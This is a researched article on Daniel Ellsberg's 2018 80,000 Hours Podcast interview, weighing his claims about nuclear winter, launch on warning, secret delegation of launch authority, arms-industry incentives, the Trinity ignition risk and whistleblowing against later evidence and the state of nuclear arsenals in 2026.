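# Daniel Ellsberg's 2018 interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast: nuclear arsenals, secrecy and the duties of insiders

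## The interview and its claim that nuclear war would kill nearly everyone

Daniel Ellsberg (1931–2023) was an American economist and nuclear war planner who in 1971 gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. He studied at Harvard, served as a Marine Corps officer and then joined the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US government. There he specialised in nuclear strategy and in command and control, the system that carries an order to use nuclear weapons to the people who would execute it. His doctoral thesis was about how people choose when they do not know the odds, and economists still call a puzzle from it the Ellsberg paradox. From 1964 he advised on Vietnam at the Pentagon, and he spent two years in South Vietnam.

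He turned against the war, failed to change policy from inside, and leaked the Papers. Prosecutors charged him, and he faced life in prison. Government agents tapped his phone without a warrant and broke into his psychiatrist's office to look for material to discredit him. In 1973 the judge dismissed the case for government misconduct. The podcast's introduction calls this a mistrial, but the dismissal was a better outcome for Ellsberg, since prosecutors can usually try a defendant again after a mistrial.

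The podcast belongs to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Rob Wiblin, then its director of research, interviewed Ellsberg for well over two hours about *The Doomsday Machine: Confessions of a Nuclear War Planner*, Ellsberg's 2017 memoir of his nuclear work. 80,000 Hours released the interview on 24 September 2018 as episode 43 and later rebroadcast it with shorter notes. *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) contains a full transcript below a set of "Highlights" that trim and smooth Ellsberg's sentences. The transcript mistakenly has Nelson Mandela coming to power in "north Africa" and misspells the name of the climate scientist Alan Robock in two ways.

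### The vocabulary of nuclear war planning

The bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki were fission weapons. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission bomb as its trigger and can be a thousand times as powerful. The Hiroshima bomb had an explosive yield of about 15 kilotons, equivalent to 15,000 tons of TNT. The United States and Russia can strike each other with bombers, with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), most of which sit in fixed silos, and with submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), which are much harder for an enemy to locate and destroy. The official purpose of these weapons is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by convincing the potential attacker that retaliation would cause it unbearable harm.

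Missile silos are in known locations, so an enemy can target them. Both countries therefore keep the option of launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors indicate an incoming attack, before any explosion confirms it. Delegation means giving commanders below the president authority to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances, so that a bomb on Washington cannot prevent a response.

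Ellsberg complains that people often confuse first use with first strike. First use means starting a nuclear war with any nuclear weapon, however small. A first strike is a long-range attack on the rival's homeland before the rival's warheads have landed on one's own. By that definition, a launch on warning is a first strike, even if everyone involved believes they are retaliating.

Ellsberg uses "doomsday machine" to mean an arsenal and war plan that would kill most people on Earth if carried out, whoever fired first. The label depends on nuclear winter, because blast and radiation alone would not kill that many people. Nuclear winter is the cooling and crop failure predicted to follow if smoke from burning cities reaches the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight.

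### From burning cities to famine

When Wiblin asked for the book's main points, Ellsberg began with the smoke from burning cities. He said the war plans of both countries involve thousands of warheads and hundreds of cities. Most of the targets are military, but many of those are in or near cities. If thermonuclear weapons hit 100 to 200 cities, the fires would send smoke into the stratosphere, where it would spread around the globe and cut the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface by about 70%. Harvests would fail worldwide for up to a decade. The world stores about 60 days of food, so losing even one year of harvests would starve nearly everyone. He thought about 1% of humanity might survive, mostly in Australia and New Zealand, by eating fish and molluscs. Most large animals would die out, as they did after the asteroid impact some 66 million years ago.

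Sixty days of food for everyone would feed about one person in six for a year, if it were rationed that way, or about 1.6% of people for ten years. Ellsberg's survival figure therefore fits a decade without harvests much better than the single year he says would be enough, unless the stocks rot, burn or end up in the wrong places, which might happen in such a war.

If the chain holds, the country that attacks would starve along with its victim, even if the victim never fired back. Retaliation would only add smoke and bring on the famine sooner. Destroying the enemy's missiles would save nobody, although the US Air Force and its contractors promoted many of these weapons for that purpose. This is why Ellsberg calls US policy the threat of an insane action.

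He also described a smaller war, in which India and Pakistan might use 100 fission weapons on each other's cities, 50 from each side. He said sunlight would fall by about 7%, harvests would shrink, and between one and two billion of the world's worst-fed people would starve. He rounded this to a third of humanity, but even two billion was closer to a quarter of the population in 2018. The scenario goes back to *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), in which Robock, Brian Toon and colleagues ran a climate model with the smoke from 100 Hiroshima-size bombs, less than 0.03% of the explosive yield of the world's arsenals at that time. They found cooling and reduced rainfall that lasted for years.

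### Wiblin's challenge

Wiblin said he had spoken to smart people who doubted the theory, or at least thought it an open question whether the particles would rise high enough to stay up. Ellsberg, who until then had used the phrase "we now know", answered more modestly, "I don't have a personal view. I'm not a scientist." He said he had to choose whom to rely on, and he relied on Robock and Toon.

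Wiblin had just told Ellsberg about a new paper from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, which disputed the India–Pakistan result. Ellsberg objected that its computer model was classified and that the laboratory had so far refused to share it, so nobody outside could repeat the work. He wondered whether the team had picked the right kind of target. He also noted that the paper did not address a larger, thermonuclear war between the United States and Russia. These are fair points, though at least one came from a party to the dispute. Later in the interview, Ellsberg says Robock told him that same day that secret data are not science.

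He then conceded that the main uncertainty was whether that much smoke would reach the stratosphere. A government scientist he trusted had told him there was some doubt about this, but very little about what would follow if it did. Ellsberg agreed that more research was needed and said he could think of no better use of his time than urging Congress to pay for it.

### How high the smoke would rise

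The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) explains why the height that soot reaches matters so much. In the lower atmosphere, rain and settling remove soot relatively quickly. In the stratosphere, the air grows warmer with height, which suppresses vertical mixing, and soot can stay for years. Sunlight also heats the dark particles, and the warmed air carries them higher.

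Whether a burning city can send soot that high depends first on how much fuel it has per square metre. With enough fuel and little wind, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, which sucks in air from all sides and drives smoke upward in a strong column. With less fuel, the fire tends to move along a front with the wind, as most forest fires do, and its smoke stays lower.

The Los Alamos paper was *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), by Jon Reisner and colleagues. They used the same India–Pakistan scenario but simulated the early stages in detail, from the fireball through the spread of the fire, then fed the results into a model of the whole Earth system. They found limited and short-lived temperature changes, mostly around the Arctic, and no nuclear winter. According to *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares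 the two groups' work, they disagree about early steps in the scenario, namely the source of the soot and the kind of fire that a bombed city would produce.

Robock and colleagues argued in a published comment that the simulated target held too little fuel to make a firestorm, and the Los Alamos team answered in the same journal with *Reply to comment by Robock et al* (2019). Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps made a more damaging criticism in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere* (2022). When moist air rises, its water vapour condenses and releases heat, which pushes the plume further up. Tarshish and Romps found that firestorm plumes need this heat to reach the stratosphere, and that the Los Alamos simulation had left it out.

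A third study, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulated the same 100 weapons of 15 kilotons. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) used a standard weather model to simulate individual fire plumes, then fed the resulting soot into a climate model. ZME Science reported that fires in dense city centres cooled the world by 1 to 1.5°C, while fires in suburbs had little or no effect. This looks like the most informative of the three results, because it shows how two competent groups could reach opposite conclusions by assuming fires in different kinds of urban area. It also bears on Ellsberg's suspicion of Los Alamos, since Livermore designs nuclear weapons too and its scientists did not rule out the cooling.

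Researchers draw different conclusions from real fires. Smoke from Canadian wildfires entered the stratosphere in August 2017 and was still there eight months later, according to Discover's *Nuclear Winter Researcher*, and the atmospheric scientist Pengfei Yu points out that burning cities would send up far more soot. Reisner et al. cite forest fires and volcanic eruptions as evidence that such events have little lasting effect on the climate.

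This dispute concerns a war fought with 100 small bombs. For the large war that Ellsberg mainly had in mind, his figure for lost sunlight has support. Joshua Coupe, who simulated a war between the United States and Russia, told the earth-science magazine Eos that sunlight at the surface fell by around 75% within the first couple of years, and global rainfall dropped by about 58%. But such simulations start with the soot already high in the atmosphere, and whether it would get there is disputed. When Eos asked Reisner for comment, he called the climate impact unresolved.

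Researchers at the University of Exeter modelled a small nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. In their simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year, with drops of around 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States, and the effects lasted roughly six years (*Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*, University of Exeter, 2026).

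### How many would starve

Later research supports Ellsberg's physics better than his death tolls. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues modelled how six quantities of soot, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes, would affect climate, crops and fisheries, and estimated how many people the remaining food could support if international trade stopped. The largest war, with 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons, left more than five billion people without food by the end of the second year. The smallest, an India–Pakistan war with 100 Hiroshima-size bombs, left about 255 million without food, roughly a quarter of the lower figure Ellsberg gave. The number did not pass two billion until the modelled war involved 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each.

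So the researchers on whom Ellsberg relied now predict that, in their worst case, nuclear war would kill most of humanity, but not 99% of it. They also assume that people would not effectively replace the lost harvests, for example by switching crops. Ellsberg was closer to their findings on the survivors. Proto Thema's 2022 headline, *Nuclear winter would starve billions but some countries may be spared*, gives both findings, and Australia and New Zealand are among the countries that would fare best.

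### The study that Congress ordered

Ellsberg wanted a body like the National Academy of Sciences, which has done classified work before, to conduct a study using the real targets, yields and burst heights, which he said only the Defense Department has. He thought a Republican Congress would never pay for it and a Democratic one probably wouldn't either. A divided Congress later did so through Section 3171 of the defence act for 2021, which required the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that runs the weapons laboratories, to commission a review from the National Academies. They published it in June 2025.

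The study's stated design is close to what Ellsberg asked for. In a classified phase, only National Academies committee members with security clearances examined how modellers estimate the smoke from nuclear fires. An unclassified phase covered the rest of the chain of effects, from the fires to farming and society, but left out radioactive fallout. The committee described four scenarios, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, assuming that countries would fire about half of their stockpiles.

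Ellsberg wanted an estimate of what the actual war plan would do, but the committee instead listed what scientists would need to know before making one. It ran no models of its own and did not connect any scenario to an outcome, so its report gives no estimate of what 2,000 warheads would do to the world's harvests. The committee judged climate simulation relatively robust and the understanding of fires and human behaviour much weaker, with uncertainty growing at every step. It mainly recommended that federal agencies organise systematic comparisons between models.

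Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that the committee mostly avoided saying which studies deserve more trust. He writes that since the 1980s, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have tended to find severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have tended to doubt it. He thinks institutional interest explains much of this difference. The pattern is real, but the Livermore result doesn't fit it well, and even if weapons scientists have a motive to doubt severe cooling, that doesn't show the cooling would occur. A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

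### If nuclear winter is only possible

A sympathetic reviewer of *The Doomsday Machine* from the effective-altruism community concluded that the research did not support Ellsberg's certainty, and added that a serious threat needs no exaggeration. Later research supports this conclusion, since it shows that a large war could cause nuclear winter but nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is.

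This does little to weaken Ellsberg's moral case. He told Wiblin that the physicists who tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 knew of a slim chance that it would ignite the atmosphere, and that Enrico Fermi put the chance at 10%. Ellsberg thought that even a one-in-a-million chance was too high to accept when victory was already assured. The same reasoning applies to nuclear winter, even if it is uncertain. A one-in-ten chance of five billion deaths is 500 million expected deaths. Blast and fire would directly kill about 360 million more people in the largest war that Xia and colleagues considered.

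Uncertainty about the smoke weakens the strategic case more. If smoke is certain to starve the attacker, a first strike is suicide, and a president who hears that missiles are on the way has no decision left to make. Ross notes that civilian scientists call this self-assured destruction. If starvation is not certain, a first strike becomes a gamble, and a planner might persuade himself that an attack on remote silos would raise too little smoke to matter. For a war between the United States and Russia, Ellsberg has a second argument that doesn't depend on a climate model, which is that enough submarines would survive any first strike to destroy the attacker's society. That argument doesn't apply to an attack on a country with few means of hitting back. Ellsberg himself said that an American attack on the Soviet Union in 1961, or on North Korea in 2018, might have killed no Americans at home.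 In those cases only the smoke would harm the attacker's country, and its effect would depend on how many cities burned and how well they burned.

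## How institutions keep weapons that no leader wants to use

Ellsberg did not think anyone had set out to build a doomsday machine. He told Wiblin that no American or Soviet leader ever decided to wipe out life on Earth, but that they were all willing to threaten it, and had to prepare to carry out the threat to make it believable. He called this normal or organisational insanity, meaning behaviour that would look mad in one person but that an organisation expects and rewards. His argument, which he never set out in order, involves six mechanisms, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

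### Inflated threats

The US Air Force gained money, bases and promotions from having a strong enemy. In August 1961 Ellsberg visited the Omaha headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers and missiles. Its commander estimated that the Soviet Union had 1,000 ICBMs. The United States had 40, and a month later Ellsberg learned that the Soviets had four.

Ellsberg and his RAND colleagues had been working out how to stop a surprise attack by the Soviet Union, which had no means of launching one. They also thought the Soviets would be very hard to frighten. His mentor Albert Wohlstetter reasoned that because the Soviets had recovered from losing at least 20 million people in the Second World War, only a threat to kill more than that would deter them.

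Not everyone in the government believed the false estimate. In *The Doomsday Doctrine* (2019), a Philosophy Talk radio conversation, Ellsberg said the Army and Navy were reporting only a few Soviet missiles at the time, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap. Ellsberg also believes the Air Force's top leaders knew the truth from satellite photographs. That is hard to reconcile with the commander's estimate of 1,000, unless the commander was misleading his own planners or his superiors had withheld the truth from him too.

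The Soviets made the same mistake about the Americans. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents a Pentagon contractor's 1995 study based on interviews with Soviet officers, analysts and weapons builders. Almost all of them had believed that the United States was preparing a first strike. One reason was that American silos were close together and had little protection, so Soviet commanders concluded that the missiles were meant to be fired first.

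### Use them or lose them

An ICBM takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia. With both sides ready to launch on warning, a false alarm could start a war before anyone found the mistake. Ellsberg thought this was the greatest danger.

In November 1979 computers at the North American air-defence command displayed a training scenario as a real attack. Ellsberg says that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was reaching for the telephone to wake President Carter when he heard that the alarm was false. In September 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as American launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. The KGB's main objective since 1981 had been to spot preparations for a nuclear strike, according to History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare*. In 1995 Russian radar operators detected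 a research rocket launched from Norway, and President Yeltsin's aides opened his nuclear briefcase.

People caught the error each time. Ellsberg attributed this to luck, though a defender of the system could call it a success, and three cases are too few to show which view is right. RAND, his former employer, still lists a false alarm as one of three main ways an accidental nuclear war with Russia could start.

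Ellsberg's main objection is that advisers would tell the president he must launch the missiles or lose them, without adding that the choice hardly matters when submarines would survive on both sides. A president who refused to launch might not be able to prevent one. The codes he carries only prove who he is, and he has no physical means of stopping a launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, doubted that the Air Force would obey an order to hold fire if it was convinced that an attack was coming.

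### Deterrents that nobody knew about

Delegating launch authority removes an enemy's temptation to bomb Washington first, but only if the enemy knows about it, and American presidents kept it secret. Ellsberg found this crazy because secret delegation carried the risk of an unauthorised launch without the deterrent benefit.

Declassified documents confirm most of his account. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, published orders that let a few top commanders use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president after a Soviet attack on the United States or a major American force abroad. An attack on forces abroad did not have to be nuclear. In the 1964 election campaign, President Johnson denied that any such authority existed, although he had renewed it that March.

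The documents are less clear about how far down the authority went. According to the episode page, it went "alarmingly far down the chain of command", and Ellsberg says senior commanders passed it to their own subordinates because they too could lose contact. The Pacific headquarters in Hawaii was cut off from Washington for part of every day. But the National Security Archive, a research group that pursues the release of secret records, found that Eisenhower did not want his commanders to pass the authority on without his specific approval. His orders don't prove that they obeyed. By 1968 the Pentagon had written rules for passing on a top commander's "personal authority" if he was unavailable.

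Until October 1968, the arrangement included standing orders worse than anything Ellsberg described to Wiblin. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) reports that they called for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. They applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible. Johnson changed the orders after his advisers called them dangerous. As of 2012, the government had not revealed whether any delegation survived, so Ellsberg's statement that it continues is unconfirmed.

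The secrecy also had a reason. In 1958 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, worried that if allied governments learned of the instructions, they would restrict American nuclear weapons on their soil or expel American forces. Hiding the instructions from allies made sense for a diplomat, even though it also hid them from the enemy they were supposed to deter.

The Soviet counterpart was Perimeter, which Western writers call Dead Hand. David Hoffman, who wrote a book about it, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders in the late 1970s had begun to fear a strike that would kill them before they could respond. The episode page describes computers that would automatically launch all remaining missiles if they detected an attack and could not reach the leadership, and RAND also calls the system automated. In the study that Burr and Savranskaya published, Soviet officials contradict one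 another. General Andrian Danilevich said the military had explored an automatic trigger and dropped it as too dangerous. Several others said it was deployed, but that commanders would switch it on only in a crisis.

In Hoffman's account, quoted in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, leaders who feared an attack would give permission in advance, and duty officers in a deep bunker would then decide whether to launch special rockets that transmit firing orders to the other missiles. This is less frightening than the system described on the episode page because it needs both permission and human operators, though the officers would be deciding with almost no information. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, says the system still works.

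Ellsberg's third example is Cuba. In October 1962 Khrushchev had nuclear warheads on the island, without locks, and did not tell Kennedy. Ellsberg thought Khrushchev could have won the crisis by letting American aircraft photograph one or two of them, since no president would invade a nuclear-armed island. He may be right, but when the Joint Chiefs considered that there might be warheads on the island, they proposed giving nuclear weapons to the invasion force, and civilian leaders refused. Castro urged Khrushchev to strike first if the Americans invaded, although the Cuban army was organised for a guerrilla war against an occupier.

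### Studies that nobody orders

The Air Force and its suppliers have no reason to pay for a study that might weaken their case for new missiles. Ellsberg said the Defense Department had never realistically examined the smoke from its own war plan, and that Robock and Toon had asked to brief senior officials without success. The danger is that a president would decide without knowing the smoke's effects. Secrecy also worsened ignorance within the government. Burr notes that even people writing top-secret studies of weaknesses in the command system could not discuss delegation.

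A Soviet Defence Ministry study in 1968 concluded that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. At an exercise in 1972, Brezhnev heard a briefing that put Soviet deaths at 80 million. He trembled when officers then asked him to press a button, and he asked whether this was definitely an exercise. The Soviet arsenal kept growing nonetheless. In the early 1980s, Castro was pressing Moscow to take a harder line and even suggesting nuclear strikes, but he stopped after Soviet officials explained what strikes on the United States would do to Cuba's environment.

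### Profits, jobs and careers

Weapons contracts bring profits to companies, jobs to towns, donations to politicians and second careers to retiring officers. Ellsberg told Mecklin (2018), in *Daniel Ellsberg on dismantling the doomsday machine*, that the spending reaches all 50 states, which makes it very hard to cut. He told Philosophy Talk that 150 missiles supported the town of Minot, North Dakota, and that someone in Congress had told him the base could not close because the town would go bankrupt.

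Ellsberg went much further with Wiblin, calling the Cold War a marketing campaign for warplanes. He had recently read a book by Frank Kofsky, who argued that aircraft makers faced ruin when military orders collapsed in 1945 and needed a new enemy. When Wiblin asked how confident he was in this explanation, Ellsberg said, "It's relatively new for me, frankly," and added that there had been far too little research on it.

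The best evidence for a weaker version comes from the Soviet Union, which had no private arms companies. In interviews that Burr and Savranskaya published, former Soviet officials said the defence industry delivered more missiles than the armed forces wanted and kept obsolete models in production. When someone proposed cuts, industry officials objected that workers would lose their jobs. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded that industry had so much power. If the former officials were right, factories and ministries can keep an arms race going without shareholders, so profit is only one form of a more general pressure to keep producing weapons.

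Profit also doesn't explain why the American stockpile fell from more than 30,000 warheads in the 1960s to fewer than 4,000, though companies can still earn a great deal by building newer missiles for a smaller force. Ellsberg's account explains why particular weapons survive better than it explains why the Cold War began.

### Leaders who want to stay in office

Mikhail Gorbachev was Ellsberg's hero, the person he thought had done the most good in the past century. Yet Gorbachev continued a secret biological weapons programme inherited from Brezhnev, which breached a treaty and kept huge stocks of anthrax. Larry Brilliant, who had helped to eradicate smallpox, asked Gorbachev how he could have done it. Gorbachev replied that the military had threatened to overthrow him, and he did not want to lose his reforms and his cuts in nuclear weapons.

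Ellsberg got the story from Brilliant's memoir, which repeats Gorbachev's own excuse. The threat is at least plausible, since hardliners including the defence minister did try to remove Gorbachev in August 1991. Ellsberg is interested in how ordinary the choice was. A leader who thinks he is doing good can justify almost any single concession by pointing to everything he would lose along with his job.

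Ellsberg saw a milder case in Barack Obama, who favoured scrapping ICBMs and renouncing first use. Obama instead agreed to modernise the whole arsenal, which Ellsberg said would cost $1.7 trillion. Obama did this to win votes from Senator Jon Kyl and others for New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons. The Senate approved the treaty in 2010, though Kyl voted against it.

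### What the threats achieved

Unlike many opponents of nuclear weapons, Ellsberg conceded that nuclear threats had worked at least once. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, surrounded by Soviet divisions, and NATO could not have defended it with conventional forces. He believed the Soviets stayed out only because they thought the United States might start a nuclear war over the city.

Defenders of deterrence can add that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly in more than four decades of hostility. The study that Burr and Savranskaya published found that American analysts had underestimated how strongly the Soviet leadership was deterred. This supports deterrence, but also suggests a much smaller arsenal would have been enough. Decades without a nuclear war are also only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year,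 there would still be about a 60% chance of getting through fifty years without one.

There is also a serious case for keeping ICBMs. An attacker would need hundreds of warheads to destroy the 400 American missiles in their silos, and nobody could mistake such an attack for anything else. Without the silos, a handful of submarine and bomber bases would be the main targets. The missiles are a backup in case an enemy learns to find submarines at sea.

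In 2015, James Mattis, then a retired general, asked the Senate whether it was time to remove the land-based missiles, saying this would reduce the danger from false alarms. In 2017, as defence secretary, he said he had become convinced that the country needed them. Ellsberg might attribute the change to the institution's influence, though Mattis may simply have heard better arguments.

The insurance argument is the stronger of the two, because Ellsberg's alternative depends so heavily on submarines. But neither argument requires launch on warning, since missiles meant to make an attack harder serve that purpose while they are in their silos. The United States could therefore keep its ICBMs and give up firing them on warning. That would remove much of the danger if commanders kept to the policy during a crisis, but Ellsberg didn't trust them to. Several people who had run the system agreed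 with him about the missiles, including the former defence secretary William Perry and James Cartwright, a former head of the command in charge of American nuclear forces.

### Ellsberg's plan

Each of Ellsberg's proposals targets a particular part of the nuclear system, and he thought the United States should adopt them even if Russia did not.

- **No first use** would remove the threat to start a nuclear war on behalf of allies. Ellsberg said NATO spent 12 times as much on defence as Russia and could defend even the Baltic states with conventional weapons.
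- **No launch on warning** would mean that a false alarm could not start a war by itself.
- **Scrapping the ICBMs** would remove the weapons that put the president under pressure to decide in minutes.
- **Far fewer SLBMs** would take the same pressure off Russia. New fuses allow American submarine missiles to destroy hardened silos, and Russia relies on its silos because American forces can track many of its submarines. A false alarm in Moscow is more believable when the attack it seems to show is possible.
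- **About 100 warheads per country** would end any pretence of being able to disarm the other side.

The last figure draws partly on the thinking of Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. York asked how many weapons it takes to deter an enemy who is rational enough to be deterred, and answered one, ten, or at most a hundred. He set the upper limit by asking how many people any one person should be able to kill. A hundred weapons could kill about 60 million people in a day or two, as many as died in the Second World War, and he thought nobody should have more power than that. He believed the right number was closer to one than to a hundred.

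Ellsberg's ceiling of 100 weapons does not quite meet his own standard. He said no country should be able to starve a third of humanity, but in the India–Pakistan scenario he cited, 100 small bombs in total would do that. He seems to have known this, since he called 100 a first step and said later that limits of 10 or 20 would make nuclear winter impossible. Small forces can also be more vulnerable to attack. One American missile submarine can carry about 90 warheads, so a country with 100 would have to spread them thinly over several submarines, or an enemy might destroy nearly all of them at once. Ellsberg accepted that a small but vulnerable force could be more dangerous than today's arsenals.

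Ellsberg did not support an immediate ban. In 2017, 122 countries had voted for a treaty outlawing nuclear weapons, but none of them had any. He could not condemn China for keeping some weapons when it faced hostile nuclear powers. He also did not want the United States to disarm alone, because a Russian monopoly might encourage reckless actions that led to war. He thought countries that feared invasion would not give up their weapons until there were trustworthy ways to verify disarmament and settle disputes.

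Wiblin suggested helping Russia to detect attacks more reliably. Ellsberg called this a "really terrible idea", because it would improve a launch-on-warning system that should not exist. This is one of his weaker arguments. He admitted that Russia's warning network had decayed and that repairing it would make the world safer. He also thought Russia would probably keep its ICBMs, and as long as it does, everyone benefits if its sensors are accurate.

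### The arsenals in 2026

Governments have mostly moved away from Ellsberg's plan. New START, which capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026, and no treaty replaced its limits. Each country has around 4,000 warheads in its stockpile, roughly forty times Ellsberg's ceiling.

The United States is also replacing its ICBMs. In 2024 the estimated cost of the new missile, Sentinel, rose to about $141 billion, 81% above the earlier estimate. After an increase that large, the Pentagon must end a programme unless it certifies that the weapon is essential and that no cheaper alternative would do, and it certified Sentinel. Northrop Grumman is building the missile after Boeing withdrew from the competition in 2019.

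China has changed the most. Ellsberg praised it as the sanest of the large nuclear powers, with about 300 warheads, a promise never to use them first and no interest in matching its rivals. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads by mid-2024 and expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. China has also built about 300 new silos for ICBMs, the kind of weapon Ellsberg most wanted to abolish.

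Ellsberg anticipated some of this in 2018, when he said that China was considering more missiles and launch on warning. He blamed American missile defences and preparations for war, which gave Beijing reason to doubt that a small force would still deter an attack. China still promises not to use nuclear weapons first, but the Pentagon believes it is moving towards launch on warning. If so, leaders in Washington, Moscow and Beijing will have only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real.

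## Secrecy, whistleblowing and career advice for insiders

Ellsberg thought hiding a deterrent was absurd, but he also objected more broadly that secrecy let a few people gamble with everyone's lives without asking them. His example was the first atomic bomb test, code-named Trinity.

### The Trinity gamble

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might then cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to run the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea seriously enough to report it to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, did the calculation and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview reprinted in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023). Bethe thought that later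 work by Emil Konopinski had settled the question before the bomb was tested.

Ellsberg explained Fermi's 10% as an allowance for anything the theorists had overlooked. The figure comes from a remark that Ellsberg quotes in his book. *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction* (2018) reproduces the remark, in which Fermi said that ignition would be a miracle and added, "I reckon the chance of a miracle to be about ten percent."

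This sounds like a joke, and probably one Fermi made regularly. In a recollection printed in Jones's *Where Is Everybody?*, Teller says that in about 1950 Fermi gave a 10% chance that someone would find an object moving faster than light within ten years. Teller calls ten percent "the well known figure for a Fermi miracle". Fermi also took bets before the Trinity test on whether the bomb would destroy the world. Bethe thought he was trying to relieve the tension, and *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test, also treats the bets as a joke.

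Other estimates were far lower. Compton reportedly said in 1959 that he had approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. Ellsberg spoke of two or three in a million, which is several times higher, and Bethe said there was no chance. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a one-in-three-million chance of killing them all amounts to fewer than 800 expected deaths, while a 10% chance amounts to 230 million.

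Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons whose comments Horgan includes, doesn't accept all of Ellsberg's argument, but he thinks Ellsberg showed that the worry about igniting the atmosphere was not obvious nonsense at the time, and that Bethe later played it down. David Hawkins, the bomb project's official historian, told Ellsberg that nobody had proved the chance was zero before the test. In 1946 Konopinski, Teller and a colleague concluded that a fusion reaction in air would lose energy too fast to spread, but they still called for more work because the experimental evidence was thin. Later calculations confirmed that no bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

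Trinity was therefore much safer than Ellsberg made it sound. His complaint about who made the decision is harder to dismiss. There is no evidence that anyone told President Truman about the risk. Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, but Germany had already surrendered by the time of the test. Physicists could estimate the danger, but they had no special authority to decide how much risk was worth taking to defeat Japan. In March 1946, before an underwater test, the physicist Percy Bridgman warned that the argument for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider.

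### Castle Bravo

Ellsberg's second example did go wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Ellsberg said its yield of 15 megatons was three times the largest yield scientists had thought possible. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, lists a predicted yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, so the actual yield was two and a half times the prediction and almost double the top of the range.

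The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and Ellsberg said the designers had expected one of them, lithium-7, to contribute nothing. But neutrons turned it into tritium, which fuses very energetically, according to The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People*. Ellsberg saw this as the kind of oversight Fermi had feared. The mistake is good evidence that experts can be too sure of their error margins, but it doesn't make 10% a reasonable figure for Trinity, because burning the atmosphere would have required temperatures far beyond those of any weapon then under consideration.

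Bravo is the better example of the harm secrecy can do. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) describes how fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat 14 miles outside the official danger area. The US Navy had set that area to keep foreign observers away, not to protect anyone's health, and the crew had no warning of a test. All 23 fishermen were contaminated, and one, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Ellsberg misremembered him as dead when the boat reached port. The people of two Marshall Islands atolls waited two days for evacuation, though the head of the Atomic Energy Commission later claimed it was immediate.

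The world found out because the boat returned home, and the outcry helped produce the 1963 treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests. This supports Ellsberg's belief in disclosure, although the news came from the victims and didn't require anyone inside the programme to break a promise.

### When a promise of silence stops binding

Ellsberg pointed out that people with security clearances have usually signed a nondisclosure agreement, much like a company employee's, though they often say they have taken an oath. He thought they should sign with the private reservation that they will keep a secret only as long as doing so does not unjustly condemn other people to death, or conceal crimes, unconstitutional acts or enormously reckless behaviour.

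Ellsberg's example from outside government was the tobacco industry, where two insiders broke confidentiality agreements. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, copied thousands of pages of the company's documents. Jeffrey Wigand, the company's head of research until it fired him in 1993, later testified and gave a television interview.

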